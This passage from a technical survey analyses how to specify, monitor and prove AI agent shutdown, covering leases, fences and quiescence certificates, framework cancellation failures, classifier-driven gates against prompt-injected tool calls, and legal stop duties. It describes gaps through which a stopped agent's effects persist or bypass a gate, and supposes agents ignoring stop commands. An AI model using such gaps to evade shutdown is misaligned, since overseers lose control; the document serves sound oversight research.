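so the agent is either halted or holds a valid lease at every position. This is a safety property, since the first position at which the agent runs without a lease completes a bad prefix.

The lease rule also sets a shutdown deadline. Suppose each renewal lasts 60 seconds and the operator's computer stops renewing as soon as the operator gives a stop command. The last renewal came no later than the command, so the lease expires at most 60 seconds after the command. An agent that obeys the rule has halted by then, so it satisfies G(stop → F_[0,60] halted) even if it never receives the command.

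In the following run, a supervisor next to the invoice agent requests a renewal every 20 seconds. If it gets no answer, it retries every second.

| Time | What happens | Lease valid until |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The supervisor obtains the lease | 60 s |
| 20 s | It renews the lease | 80 s |
| 40 s | It renews the lease | 100 s |
| 45 s | The connection to the operator's computer fails | 100 s |
| 50 s | The operator gives a stop command, which can't get through | 100 s |
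| 60 s | The supervisor asks for a renewal and gets no answer | 100 s |
| 100 s | The lease expires, and the supervisor ends the agent | expired |

The agent halts 50 seconds after a command it never received. It could still send emails during those 50 seconds, so a lease limits but doesn't prevent the damage from a lost command.

The supervisor in this run has to end the process, so the guarantee again assumes that the mechanism works. A gate can enforce a weaker rule, G(act → valid), without ending the process. Only an act can complete a violation of this rule, and the gate can refuse acts, as in the rule about logins after a failure. Using both is sensible because the gate still refuses the agent's emails if the supervisor fails to end it at 100 seconds. The gate also covers unknown copies, provided that their effects have to pass through it, because it refuses the acts of any copy without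 a lease.

The drawback is that any long enough loss of contact stops the agent, whatever the cause. The agent would have halted at 100 seconds even if the operator had given no command at 50. With these settings, an outage shorter than about 40 seconds never stops the agent, and one of 60 seconds or more always does. Whether an outage of intermediate length stops it depends on how recently the supervisor had renewed the lease. If the operator's computer crashes, every agent that depends on it halts within a minute. A ten-minute lease would keep agents running through most outages, but it would also let an agent that ignored a stop command run for up to ten more minutes.

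Like a deadline monitor, a lease fails if its clock freezes, so the agent must not be able to influence the clock. If a renewal takes five seconds to arrive and the supervisor starts counting on arrival, a 60-second lease lasts 65 seconds from the grant. The supervisor can avoid this by counting from the time it sent the request, which always comes before the grant. A computer may also freeze just after checking the lease, resume minutes later and send the next action after the lease has expired. The last check should therefore happen as close as possible to the point where the action takes effect.

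Expiry doesn't cancel work the agent has already passed to others. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, regard short-lived permissions as effective when every use has to be checked with the issuer. But an agent may use its permission to create another credential or queue a job, and an operation prepared under the lease may take effect without another check of the lease. If the invoice agent asked the bank at 30 seconds to make a payment overnight, the payment goes ahead even though the lease ended at 100 seconds.

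Researchers in AI governance have proposed the same arrangement for hardware. An AI chip would work only with a current licence from a regulator or manufacturer and would shut down or slow down once the licence ran out. The chip may be in a data centre whose owner wants to keep it running and could tamper with its clock. The licence could instead allow a fixed number of operations, which the chip would count. Schneider's distinction between steps and seconds applies here, since a chip can stop computing but can't stop time from passing. However, such a licence would be poorly suited to emergencies. If it covered a month of normal use, the chip could run for up to a month after the regulator decided to stop it. A much shorter licence would make every data centre dependent on the licensing service.

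### Proving that the stop mechanism works

No monitor can confirm G(stop → F halted) if the agent may restart, but an engineer can sometimes prove it before deployment. The proof needs a model of the stop mechanism but, as in containment verification, not of the AI. Consider a supervisor that does the following:

1. When a stop command arrives, tell the gate to refuse every act and set a counter to 25.
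2. At each later step, finish if the agent has halted. Otherwise, subtract 1 from the counter.
3. When the counter reaches 0, end the process.

As with a limit on an agent's rounds, the counter runs out unless the agent halts first, so a halt follows in either case.

The proof assumes, as before, that terminating the process works, and also that the supervisor keeps being scheduled to run. The second is a fairness assumption, so the proof may guarantee that the process halts without setting a limit on how long that takes.

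For a larger mechanism, engineers can have a tool search for a run that violates a liveness property. *Liveness Checking of the HotStuff Protocol Family* (2023) describes two ways to do this. The tool can look for a "lasso", a run that reaches some state twice and could therefore repeat the stretch in between forever. Alternatively, it can report any run that stays too long in a state where the requirement is unmet. The second method is simpler, but it amounts to setting a deadline, so it may flag runs that are merely slow.

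Such searches usually limit the size of the model, and the limit can remove the runs that matter. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) provides an example. The protocol checks each request against a ledger of the agent's history, then approves it, refers it for review or denies it. Fernandez checked the liveness property that the protocol should eventually deny an agent that makes too many requests, along with other temporal properties and eleven safety properties.

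| Agents | Ledger size | Distinct states found | Safety properties | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3,147,864 | no violation | no violation |
| 2 | 6 | 27,648,560 | no violation | violation reported, but no example produced |
| 2 | 11 | 4,294,930,695 | no violation before the disk filled up | not settled |

In all three runs, the protocol was supposed to start denying requests once an agent had made four. The ledger has six places, so two agents can fill it with three requests each. Neither agent has then made four, and the model has no room for another request, so the protocol can never deny one. Fernandez attributes the reported violation to the ledger's limited size rather than a fault in the protocol. This explanation is plausible, but the tool ran out of memory before it could construct the offending run, so nobody has been able to check whether it matches this one.

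The search with the larger ledger, which was meant to remove the obstacle, ran for 10.5 hours and wrote 584 gigabytes of data before the disk was full. It found no safety violation among more than four billion states, but the search was incomplete and did not settle whether liveness holds with two agents. The paper's main result, that there were no violations of eleven invariants and four temporal properties, comes from the model with a single agent. Fernandez argues that the result also holds for more agents because the protocol keeps separate counts for each.

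Checking a stop mechanism this way can mislead for the same reason. If the model's log can hold only six events and the agent's ordinary work fills it, the search will contain no run in which a stop command arrives, so the tool will report that every command was obeyed. Before relying on such a result, an engineer should have the tool produce at least one run in which a command arrives while the agent is busy and the supervisor has to terminate the agent by force.

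## Whether the recorded events show that a system has stopped

A supervisor that ends the invoice agent also has to record the event "halted", and someone has to decide what that entry means. The formulas so far use the event without defining it. If the logging software writes it too early, the monitor can confirm a shutdown while the agent's work is still having effects, and the logic provides no way to detect the mistake.

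### Four meanings of "halted"

An operator might take "halted" in a log to mean any of four things. The table adapts a comparison by Zhu and Wang.

| Meaning | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stop acknowledged | The agent's software received the command or tried to carry it out | The work may continue, including tasks the agent passed to other programs |
| Process ended | One program is no longer running | Other programs may carry out jobs the agent gave them |
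| Credentials revoked | The issuer rejects one particular password or access token | Tokens derived from it may still work, and a provider may finish jobs it has already accepted |
| No effect still possible (quiescence) | Nothing started under the withdrawn authority can still produce an effect | Work under other authority continues, and past effects remain |

The first meaning is deliberately weak. MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, and A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, both treat cancellation as a request. Zhu and Wang consider this necessary because remote work may already be impossible to stop when the request arrives. An acknowledgement of the request therefore doesn't show that the work has ended.

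The meaning chosen for "halted" can reverse the verdict. The requirement G(stop → (¬act U halted)) forbids any act between a stop command and the halt. Suppose the agent acknowledges the command at position 7 and sends an email at position 8. The agent has obeyed that command if "halted" means an acknowledgement, but the email violates the requirement if it means quiescence.

Several earlier results also assumed that a halted agent doesn't act. This assumption can be false under the first three meanings. It is true by definition under the fourth, quiescence, but that is a claim about the future, so watching the agent isn't enough to establish it.

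### The message that was already in the queue

Zhu and Wang give an example, involving a remote worker (a program that carries out jobs for others), in which the first three facts hold and the fourth doesn't. In a version adapted to the invoice agent, the agent might run under the finance department's authority and pass some jobs to a worker that the sales department also uses. Before the stop command, the agent reserves a payment with a provider and queues a message instructing the worker to complete it. The operator then cancels the agent's task and gets an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's access token and sees its process end.

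All three records are correct. But the queue accepted the message before any of this happened, so the worker can still complete the payment.

The operator could prevent the payment by shutting down every program the agent had passed work to, but this would also end the worker's jobs for the sales department. If the operator leaves the worker running, the finance job may continue alongside the legitimate ones.

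### From a cut to a certificate

Zhu and Wang propose a six-step protocol that ends everything depending on one withdrawn authority and then certifies that it has done so.

1. **Cut.** A central ledger retires the authority in a single transaction, after which nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. The same transaction freezes two lists: the places where the agent's work could have an effect, and the messages that programs have already sent under the authority but not yet accounted for. Permissions that already exist continue to work for the moment.
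2. **Sorting the remaining work.** The protocol finds every task, token, queued message and scheduled job that relies on the retired authority. If another current authority would be sufficient for a task, the task can move to it through a new authorization decision, provided that the task itself doesn't change. A task that needed both authorities can't move.
3. **Fences.** Each provider, such as the mail server or the payment service, installs a fence that refuses every effect under the retired authority. If the provider accepted an effect before its fence was in place, it issues a receipt for that effect. Each provider orders events only against its own fence, so nobody has to compare clocks on different machines.
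4. **Accounting for messages.** Every message on the frozen list has a unique identifier and must have exactly one recorded end. Either a provider on the list accepted it, or a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. If a provider accepted it, the resulting job must itself be accounted for.
5. **Reports.** Each provider signs a report on its fence, its unfinished work and the messages it has sent and received.
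6. **Verdict.** A verifier checks the signed reports and combines them.

The fourth step is necessary because separate reports can all be true and still miss a message. One provider may report that its outgoing queue is empty just before it sends a message, and another may report that its incoming queue is empty just before the message arrives. The protocol matches the identifiers of sent and received messages rather than comparing totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

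The verifier has three possible verdicts:

- **quiescent**, if every fence is in place and every task, effect and message is accounted for;
- **not quiescent**, if the evidence shows a remaining way to produce an effect, or an effect that got past a fence;
- **indeterminate**, if evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

One job known to be unfinished makes the verdict "not quiescent", even if other reports are missing. Otherwise, if a provider never replies, the verdict stays indeterminate no matter how long the operator waits, because a provider that has stopped answering may still be working. A timeout never counts as success, although with a shutdown deadline it could establish a failure.

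"Indeterminate" resembles the monitor's "inconclusive" but has a different cause. A monitor with a complete log is inconclusive because later events could still decide the result. With "indeterminate", the missing facts may already be determined by events on a provider's machine that the verifier can't see.

The certificate lets the operator treat G(stop → G ¬act) as settled for the work under one authority, because the fences rule out any later act under that authority. A monitor alone can't confirm the requirement, since an act could always come next. The certificate's guarantee depends on assumptions about the fences, as a proof of containment depends on assumptions about the layer around the model. Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly certifies quiescence if nine assumptions hold, including that the list of places is complete, that every effect passes a fence and that each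 provider's report is accurate. Proving that a certificate will arrive at all requires two more assumptions, mainly that providers eventually respond and messages eventually get through.

Some providers offer no fence, no reliable way to query their unfinished work and no enforced expiry. No verifier could tell from outside whether work at such a provider will produce a late effect, so "indeterminate" is the only safe answer.

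A certificate also doesn't show that every program is idle, that the agent finished its task, or that anyone has reversed the effects of its actions. If the mail server accepted a reminder one second before its fence was in place, the certificate accounts for the reminder but doesn't cancel it.

### What the tests of the protocol covered

Zhu and Wang built a version of the protocol and ran it on 17 cases whose correct outcomes they had specified beforehand. All 17 results matched those outcomes. In seven of the cases, a worker scheduled an effect before the shutdown and attempted it afterwards.

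| Configuration | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged, no cut or fence | 2 | accepted |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | refused |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 1 | refused |
| Cut and fence, with a second process that had loaded its records before the cut | 1 | refused |

Events occurred in the same order in the first three configurations. The worker confirmed that it had scheduled the effect, and then the test software made the cut or installed the fence. The worker later acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the effect. The difference in outcome therefore comes from the fence. For operators, the second row shows that withdrawing an agent's authority centrally is not necessarily enough.

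In other tests, the verifier returned "indeterminate" for two cases with missing evidence and "not quiescent" for two with known unfinished work. In another test, the provider accepted one effect before the cut and one between the cut and the fence, and the verifier certified quiescence only after both effects had receipts.

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 traces that the researchers had altered, for example by moving the sending of a message to after the cut. They had recalculated the digital fingerprints in the altered traces so that they still matched, which meant the checker could detect the changes only by finding that the events were inconsistent.

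The tests all ran locally, used no outside provider, and wrote harmless records instead of causing real effects. They are good evidence that the design is consistent and that the fence is responsible for the results. They don't show whether existing mail, payment and cloud services can supply the necessary fences and receipts.

### Effects that arrive after a cancellation

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the model's tool calls and offers functions such as "cancel" and "time out". Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these functions in six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The relevant requirement is that after the caller observes the stop, no further effect of the run takes place. If "stopped" is the event that the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, the requirement is

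G(stopped → G ¬act).

This is a safety property, so a single late effect violates it. It applies from when the framework reports the stop rather than when the operator issues the command, so a framework could comply by delaying its report until all work had ended.

The tests used no language model. Each was a minimal program in which only the stop function varied, so the results concern the frameworks and not the behaviour of any AI model. All six frameworks violated the requirement in at least one cancellation test. The timeout results were more varied:

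- three frameworks reported a timeout, and the effect took place afterwards;
- one reported the timeout only after the overdue work had finished, which meets the requirement but misses the deadline;
- one stopped interruptible tools correctly and refused to set a timeout on tools it couldn't interrupt;
- one passed.

Whether a cancellation worked depended on the programming language and on how the framework ran the tool. An operator who sees only the word "cancelled" can't tell whether it worked. Khan describes a mismatch between what the functions' names imply and what they do, and leaves the frameworks' maintainers to decide whether each case is a bug. Two public reports from users describe the same kind of failure, so it also happens outside the tests, though the reports don't establish how often.

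Khan's remedy is a gate called SoundGate, which runs outside the framework. Each tool must get permission from the gate immediately before its effect takes place. After a run is cancelled or times out, the gate blocks all its further effects. With the gate in place, Khan found no late effects on any of the six frameworks in the tests that had previously produced them. The gate added about a millisecond to each write.

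The result depends on complete mediation, the assumption that every effect passes through the gate. Moon and Varshney's containment proof relies on the same assumption, which they call effect exclusivity. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, that tool's effects can bypass it. Khan prevents this for network traffic by having the operating system block every connection except the one to the gate. Effects through shared files or other programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

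The gate also can't undo an effect it has already allowed. If the invoice agent placed a message in an outside queue before the cancellation, the payment may still go through even though the gate worked correctly. A company that uses outside queues therefore also needs Zhu and Wang's message accounting. For a simpler agent whose effects all pass through one gate, logging "halted" when the gate closes would be enough.

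### What an observer can infer from an incomplete log

Often some relevant events never reach the company's log, for example because they happen on a provider's machine. The earlier sections classified requirements on the assumption that the monitor receives every event. If an act leaves no entry in the log, the monitor can't distinguish a bad prefix for G ¬act from a harmless one.

Bollig makes this precise by giving each observer a set of visible events. Two runs are indistinguishable to an observer if their visible parts have been the same so far. The observer knows a fact if it is true in every possible run that matches the observations. The monitor's verdicts change accordingly:

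- **true** if the observer knows that the run satisfies the requirement;
- **false** if the observer knows that it doesn't;
- **inconclusive** otherwise.

A requirement is monitorable for an observer if every sequence of observations the system can produce has a finite continuation after which the observer knows whether the requirement is met. A requirement can be monitorable even when some events are hidden from the observer. In one of Bollig's examples, the system runs for a while and then enters either a recovery mode, which follows an error, or a success mode, which rules one out. The observer sees the mode but not the error. "An error occurs at some point" is monitorable because seeing either mode tells the observer whether it is true.

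**Diagnosability** is a stricter condition for one kind of hidden event, usually called a fault. A system is diagnosable with delay D if the observer knows about every fault within D steps. In symbols,

G(fault → X^D K P fault),

where P means "now or at some earlier position", K means "the observer knows that", and X^D means "D positions later". Diagnosability is the opposite of opacity, which requires that the observer never find out.

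Bollig compares four systems. If the fault is a late effect on a provider's machine and the company sees only the provider's status, then in all four systems a run without a fault shows only "ok" forever.

| | What the company sees when a fault occurs | When it knows about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | "ok" at the fault and once more, then "alarm" forever | two steps later |
| System 2 | "ok" forever | never |
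| System 3 | a blank at the fault, then "ok" forever | at once |
| System 4 | "ok" at the fault and for any finite number of further steps, then "alarm" forever | always eventually, but within no fixed number of steps |

In System 4, an alarm follows every fault, so the company eventually detects each one. But detection has no deadline, because for any delay D, there is a run in which the status is still "ok" D steps after the fault. A company that has seen a million "ok" entries since its stop command still can't rule out that a late effect occurred at the first one.

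System 3 is diagnosable only because Bollig's observer counts positions and so detects the blank. Many logs contain an entry only when something happens. A company with such a log would see an unbroken series of "ok" entries and miss the fault, unless it had a clock to show that an entry was overdue.

Diagnosability can be used to confirm a shutdown as well as to detect failures. Bollig credits Wang, Yoo and Lafortune with the result that, for a single observer, a system is diagnosable with delay D exactly when the observer of a fault-free run can always confirm that no fault had occurred up to D steps ago. Detection gives confirmation for the following reason. Suppose a run has been fault-free so far, and another run that looks the same to the observer had a fault at least D steps ago. The observer of a diagnosable system would have detected that fault by now, and would have to report a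 fault in both runs because they look the same. But the first run has no fault to detect, so the other run can't exist. In System 1, the company can therefore confirm at any time that it had no late effects up to two steps ago. In System 4, it can never confirm this for any position.

The equivalence fails if several observers keep separate logs. Suppose every late effect appears in exactly one of two logs, the bank's or the mail provider's. Either the bank or the mail provider will always detect a late effect, but neither can confirm that none occurred, because it might be in the other's log. Someone has to combine the logs, as the verifier does in Zhu and Wang's protocol.

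An engineer with a finite-state model of the system can test for diagnosability with delay D by searching for two runs that look the same until D steps after a fault, when only one of them has had a fault. The search takes polynomial time if D is written in unary (as D marks). If the model treats every infinite path as a possible run, eventual detection implies detection within some fixed delay, for much the same reason that a finite-state system that always halts has a bound on how long it runs. System 4 can have eventual detection without a fixed delay because it excludes the path on which the alarm never comes. Such exclusions often come from fairness assumptions, so an engineer who relies on such an assumption may have no time limit on detection.

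### When a classifier supplies the events

The software records some events directly, such as "the agent called the email tool". Others depend on meaning, such as whether an email discloses confidential information. Companies increasingly leave these judgements to a classifier, often another LLM. The classifier can miss a violation or flag something harmless. If its output controls a gate, a false alarm blocks a legitimate action.

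Ray's theorem on gates assumed correct answers to such questions, but Ray also analyses what happens when the answers can be wrong. For a single decision where the gate doesn't influence the available information, each miss rate β has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, roc(β), which stays the same or rises as β falls. No combination of classifiers or rules that uses the same information can do better. A company can get closer to this limit with a better classifier, but can lower it only by giving the classifier more information.

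Ray's experiments show that detecting an unauthorized tool call can depend on knowing where the instruction came from. They included 123 pairs of tool calls with identical wording. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user, and the other followed an instruction in untrusted text that a tool had returned. A classifier that sees only the action can do no better than chance on these pairs. When the source was visible, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, but a model with 3 billion did so in only 56.1%.

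Ray also ran an agent through 949 episodes without a gate and the same number with each of two gates.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter gate | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Stricter gate | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks but also blocked most of the agent's tool calls. The lighter gate interfered little, and its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. Both gates used small models, so a company with a stronger classifier should expect a better trade-off.

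Calibration can guarantee a low miss rate, but sometimes only by blocking most or all instructions. Ray tested 23 classifiers on 132 short instructions, 35 of which counted as violations, and used a standard statistical method to set each classifier's threshold. With a target of at most 5% misses, every classifier ended up blocking everything. This is little evidence about the classifiers themselves, because the method needs at least 19 example violations to certify a 5% rate and each half of the data contained only 17 or 18. With a target of 10%, one classifier missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

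### One small error rate over 1,000 events

Even a very accurate classifier can mislead a monitor over a long run. Suppose an operator gives a stop command and the agent ignores it. A classifier reads the agent's log entries and labels each one "running" or "halted", and it wrongly chooses "halted" for 0.1% of the entries of a running agent. The monitor assumes that halts are permanent, so it outputs "true" at the first "halted" label. If the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor has falsely confirmed the shutdown after 1,000 entries is

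1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

| Error rate per entry | Chance of at least one error in 1,000 entries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.005% | 4.9% |

A wrong label does so much damage because definite verdicts are permanent. One is enough to produce a verdict that 999 correct labels can't undo. The same happens with safety properties, where a single wrong "cross" label makes the monitor output "false" forever.

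Ray gives the same formula for a gate. If an agent attempts H violations and the gate misses each with probability β, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. If only a share q of the agent's actions are violations, H counts all actions and qβ replaces β. With one violation in every 100 actions and a miss rate of 5%, the chance that at least one violation gets through in 1,000 actions is about 39%.

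Real errors are rarely independent. If the agent writes the same status message a thousand times, the classifier may misread all of them or none, which makes the chance of at least one error lower than the table suggests. Whether or not the errors are independent, that chance is at most the error rate times the number of entries. To guarantee a chance of at most 5% over 1,000 entries, the company needs an error rate of at most 0.005% per entry. Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier is that accurate would take about 60,000 independent test entries without an error.

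The company could instead require three "halted" labels in a row. If errors are independent and occur 0.1% of the time, this reduces the chance of a false confirmation to about one in a million, but it helps much less if the classifier tends to repeat the same mistake. For shutdown, the best solution is to avoid the classifier and have the fence or the supervisor record the halt.

### Pairing model-based labels with a monitor

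For events that need judgement, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses an LLM to label what happens at each step and an LTL monitor based on formula progression to check whether the sequence violates a rule. The alternative is to give an LLM the whole log and the rules in plain English and ask it to find the violations.

The researchers compared the two methods in three simulated environments, where agents delivered packages by truck, cooked meals in a text game or carried out simple science experiments. The rules concerned order and timing, such as "deliver package 2 before package 1". Several LLM agents produced the logs, and the comparison covered 40 runs. They rated each method by its F1 score, which combines the share of real violations that the method finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

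The combination of labels and monitor scored highest in all three environments. Small models used as labellers matched or beat much larger models that judged the whole log. The LLM judges had more trouble tracking events over time than recognising them, since giving them the correct label for every step didn't reliably improve their scores. In a separate test, models had to determine whether one event eventually followed another. The smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models handled this simple pattern with events up to 1,000 steps apart but were less accurate on a more complicated pattern. Most of the models in the main comparison dated from 2024 and 2025, so current models may be better judges.

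The accuracy of the labels depended more on the environment than on the model:

| Environment | Share of labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| Truck deliveries | 77–79% |
| Cooking | 87–99% |
| Science experiments | 98–99% |

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's definite verdicts are always correct if the labels are perfect. None of the labellers was perfect, and in the truck environment they were far from it. If errors were independent, a labeller with 78% accuracy would get 20 labels in a row right less than 1% of the time. The version of the monitor used in the comparison therefore starts checking the rule again after each definite verdict. One wrong label then produces one wrong report instead of a verdict that stays wrong for the rest of the log. But the verdicts are no longer permanent, and the operator gets a count of apparent violations.

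The correct answers for the comparison came from the same monitor running on perfect labels. The monitor's reasoning about time was therefore correct by definition, so it could lose points only for wrong labels, whereas an LLM judge could lose points for either. This fairly measures whether a method applies a given formula correctly, but it can't show whether the formula expresses what the rule's writer meant. The researchers had translated the rules for two of the three environments into LTL by hand.

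## How agent specifications, laws and machine standards word the requirement

A formula can also miss a rule's meaning if the rule is translated badly. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues review, LLMs translated ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. But even a perfect translation doesn't help if the rule leaves out the deadline or never defines "stopped".

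### Thirty properties for systems of agents

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties for systems in which a "host agent" splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools. Sixteen concern the host agent, and the other 14 concern the life cycle of a sub-task, which moves through states such as CREATED, DISPATCHING and IN PROGRESS.

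Most of the properties are in branching-time logic, which adds A ("on every possible continuation") and E ("on at least one"). The first is AG(request → AF response), which means every request eventually gets a response. A system satisfies it exactly when all its runs satisfy G(request → F response), so a monitor's version drops each A, but a formula with E has no such version.

| Label that Allegrini and colleagues use | Properties | Form on a single trace |
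|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 12 | "eventually", with no deadline |
| Fairness | 2 | "eventually", with no deadline |
| Completeness | 1 | "eventually", with no deadline |
| Safety | 10 | safety |
| Transition constraints | 3 | safety |
| Reachability | 2 | none |

Half of the properties therefore contain an "eventually" with no deadline, including three that are not labelled as liveness properties. The first property has the same form as G(stop → F halted), so a monitor with no further information can neither confirm nor refute it.

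Knowing the life cycle changes the result for some of the other properties. One property requires every created sub-task to end as COMPLETED, ERROR or CANCELED. A sub-task starts in CREATED and never returns to it, so for a single sub-task the property only requires that it eventually ends. This is a co-safety property, which a monitor for each sub-task can confirm. Another property forbids a sub-task from waiting indefinitely for other sub-tasks. Written as G(waiting → F ¬waiting), it is equivalent to GF ¬waiting, because F ¬waiting already holds whenever the sub-task isn't waiting. It therefore has the same unmonitorable form as GF heartbeat.

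A fourth example conflicts with stopping because it requires a sub-task in DISPATCHING to eventually reach IN PROGRESS. Users may cancel sub-tasks at various points, and a separate safety property makes CANCELED permanent. A sub-task canceled during dispatch can therefore never reach IN PROGRESS, and a monitor that relies on the permanence of CANCELED would report a violation because the system obeyed the user. Similarly, once the host agent has a plan, it must eventually start every sub-task in it, so halting permanently halfway through breaks the rule. None of the 30 properties mentions a stop command. Anyone who adopts them should accept a halt or a cancellation as an alternative outcome, as with the earlier heartbeat rule.

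The two reachability properties concern what could happen. One is described as requiring that it is always possible to reach a state in which the host agent replies, which would be AG EF response. Its formula, EF response, is weaker and requires only that some run from the start contains a reply. One observed reply confirms the formula, but no observed run can settle the stronger requirement, because a log doesn't record which continuations were possible at each moment.

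Allegrini and colleagues intend their properties for verifying a model before deployment, where an unbounded "eventually" is reasonable to prove. They leave for future work how to derive such models automatically from an agent's code.

### What "eventually" means in tools that check agents

Researchers who build checking tools tend to write different rules. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built *Agentproof*, which extracts the graph of possible steps from an agent's code and searches every path through it for violations. It can also monitor an agent as it runs. They tested it on 18 workflows of their own, some with deliberate faults. Five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten lacked a step where a human gives approval. All 15 policies they wrote fitted the tool's seven rule forms, which they describe as covering the safety part of LTL.

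Five of those policies use the form "a → F b", which looks like a liveness property. The tool gives it another meaning, namely that b must occur before a occurs again. For a stop command, this becomes

G((stop ∧ ¬halted) → X(¬stop W halted)).

This is a safety property, but it is not the shutdown requirement. The tool reports nothing if an operator gives one command and the agent ignores it forever, but it reports a violation if the operator repeats the command and the agent then halts. Henzinger and Saraç got the same verdict from a second request, but they stated the assumption behind that verdict, whereas here the assumption is part of the rule's meaning. The tool also has a form of the rule with a deadline in steps, which would suit a stop command better.

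Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still generating it. A typical rule requires a customer-service agent to identify the customer before opening an order. If a call would break a rule beyond repair, the model has to generate another. In tests on retail and airline tasks, the share of runs that complied rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. The share of tasks completed successfully also rose by about four percentage points.

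Agent-C also accepts rules such as "after opening a file, close it", but it assumes that every run ends. It never blocks a call just because the file is still open, since the agent could close it later. When the model tries to end the run, Agent-C checks for unmet obligations and marks the ending as an error if it finds any. The proof of compliance covers only runs that end without that mark.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that checks whether an agent follows the written instructions that come with its add-on "skills". An LLM translates the instructions into rules, and a solver compares the rules with the events so far. In a test on 152 runs, the tool flagged 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and 8 of the 80 that didn't. One false alarm came from a restriction on changing calendar entries in bulk. The translation dropped "bulk", so the tool flagged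 the agent for moving a single appointment.

VIGIL decides prohibitions and preconditions during the run but doesn't decide outstanding obligations until the run ends. If the run ends only when the agent halts, VIGIL can't detect a failure to shut down, because it checks the shutdown rule only after the agent has obeyed every stop command and never checks it if the agent keeps running.

Li and colleagues also found that NVIDIA's instructions for submitting computing jobs didn't limit retries, so an agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors after failed evaluations. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. The researchers call this a missing liveness specification, but the remedy, a maximum number of retries, is a safety property, because one submission over the limit is enough to show a violation.

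### Do agents need only safety rules?

These results may mean that practical rules for agents are safety properties, so little is lost if a monitor can't check other properties. Xavier and colleagues present their 15 policies as evidence for this, but they acknowledge that the same team designed the rule language and wrote the policies, so requirements that didn't fit the language were unlikely to come up.

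One of the policies suggests that the language shaped the rules. The policy is meant to ensure that deployments have approval, and is based on a control standard for managing software changes. Its formula is "deploy → F approve", which puts the approval after the deployment. None of the seven forms can directly express "approve before deploy". Under the tool's definition of F, a company that deploys once and never asks for approval complies with the policy.

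Allegrini and colleagues were not writing for a monitor, and half of their properties contain an "eventually" with no deadline. Of the 97 patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected from engineers' requirements, 42 were not monitorable. It therefore seems more likely that people write what their tools can check. This isn't necessarily bad, because it forces them to choose a deadline, but it means that policies written for a tool can't show that the tool's language is sufficient.

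The label "safety property" isn't reliable evidence either. Dantas and colleagues use it for any temporal formula about a finite plan, which would include "the agent eventually halts".

### Stop duties in law

Legislators don't write laws for runtime monitors to check. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 laws, standards and company frameworks for governing AI and finds that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four mainly concern a service or someone's right to use it.

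The best-known provision, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or some equivalent that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as December 2027 for many of them, so the date for a particular system depends on the amended text.

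The table compares this provision with other duties that Perez reproduces.

| Provision | What triggers the duty | Deadline | What counts as stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Art. 14(4)(e) | nothing; the overseer must be able to stop the system | none | a halt in a "safe state", undefined |
| EU AI Act, Art. 26(5) | the user organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk | no number | it suspends use of the system |
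| EU AI Act, Art. 79(2) | an authority finds a risk and orders action | set by the authority, at most 15 working days | the system complies, or is off the market or recalled |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Art. 60(3) | an agency head requests an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people | none | the shutdown, with details left to a ministry |
| China, 2023 rules on generative AI, Art. 14 | the provider discovers illegal content | "promptly" | it stops generating and transmitting the content |
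| China, 2026 rules on human-like AI, Art. 24 | the provider discovers a major security threat | none | it limits functions or stops the service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | the provider discovers that a licensee has disabled the required labelling of AI content | 96 hours | it revokes the licence |

The Korean provision comes closest to G(stop → F halted), which means that every stop command is eventually followed by a halt, but it makes an exception for "good cause". It sets no deadline, so no log can prove a breach. Even with a deadline, a lawyer could argue about the exception. The Chinese rules of 2026 also require a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave a conversation. Perez leaves this duty out of the count because the service keeps running for everyone else, but in form it is a stop command for one session.

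A monitor could find breaches of the two duties that have time limits, once someone has logged the order or the discovery. The limit of fifteen working days covers paperwork and product recalls, and the 96-hour limit covers missing labels, so neither specifies how fast a running system must halt.

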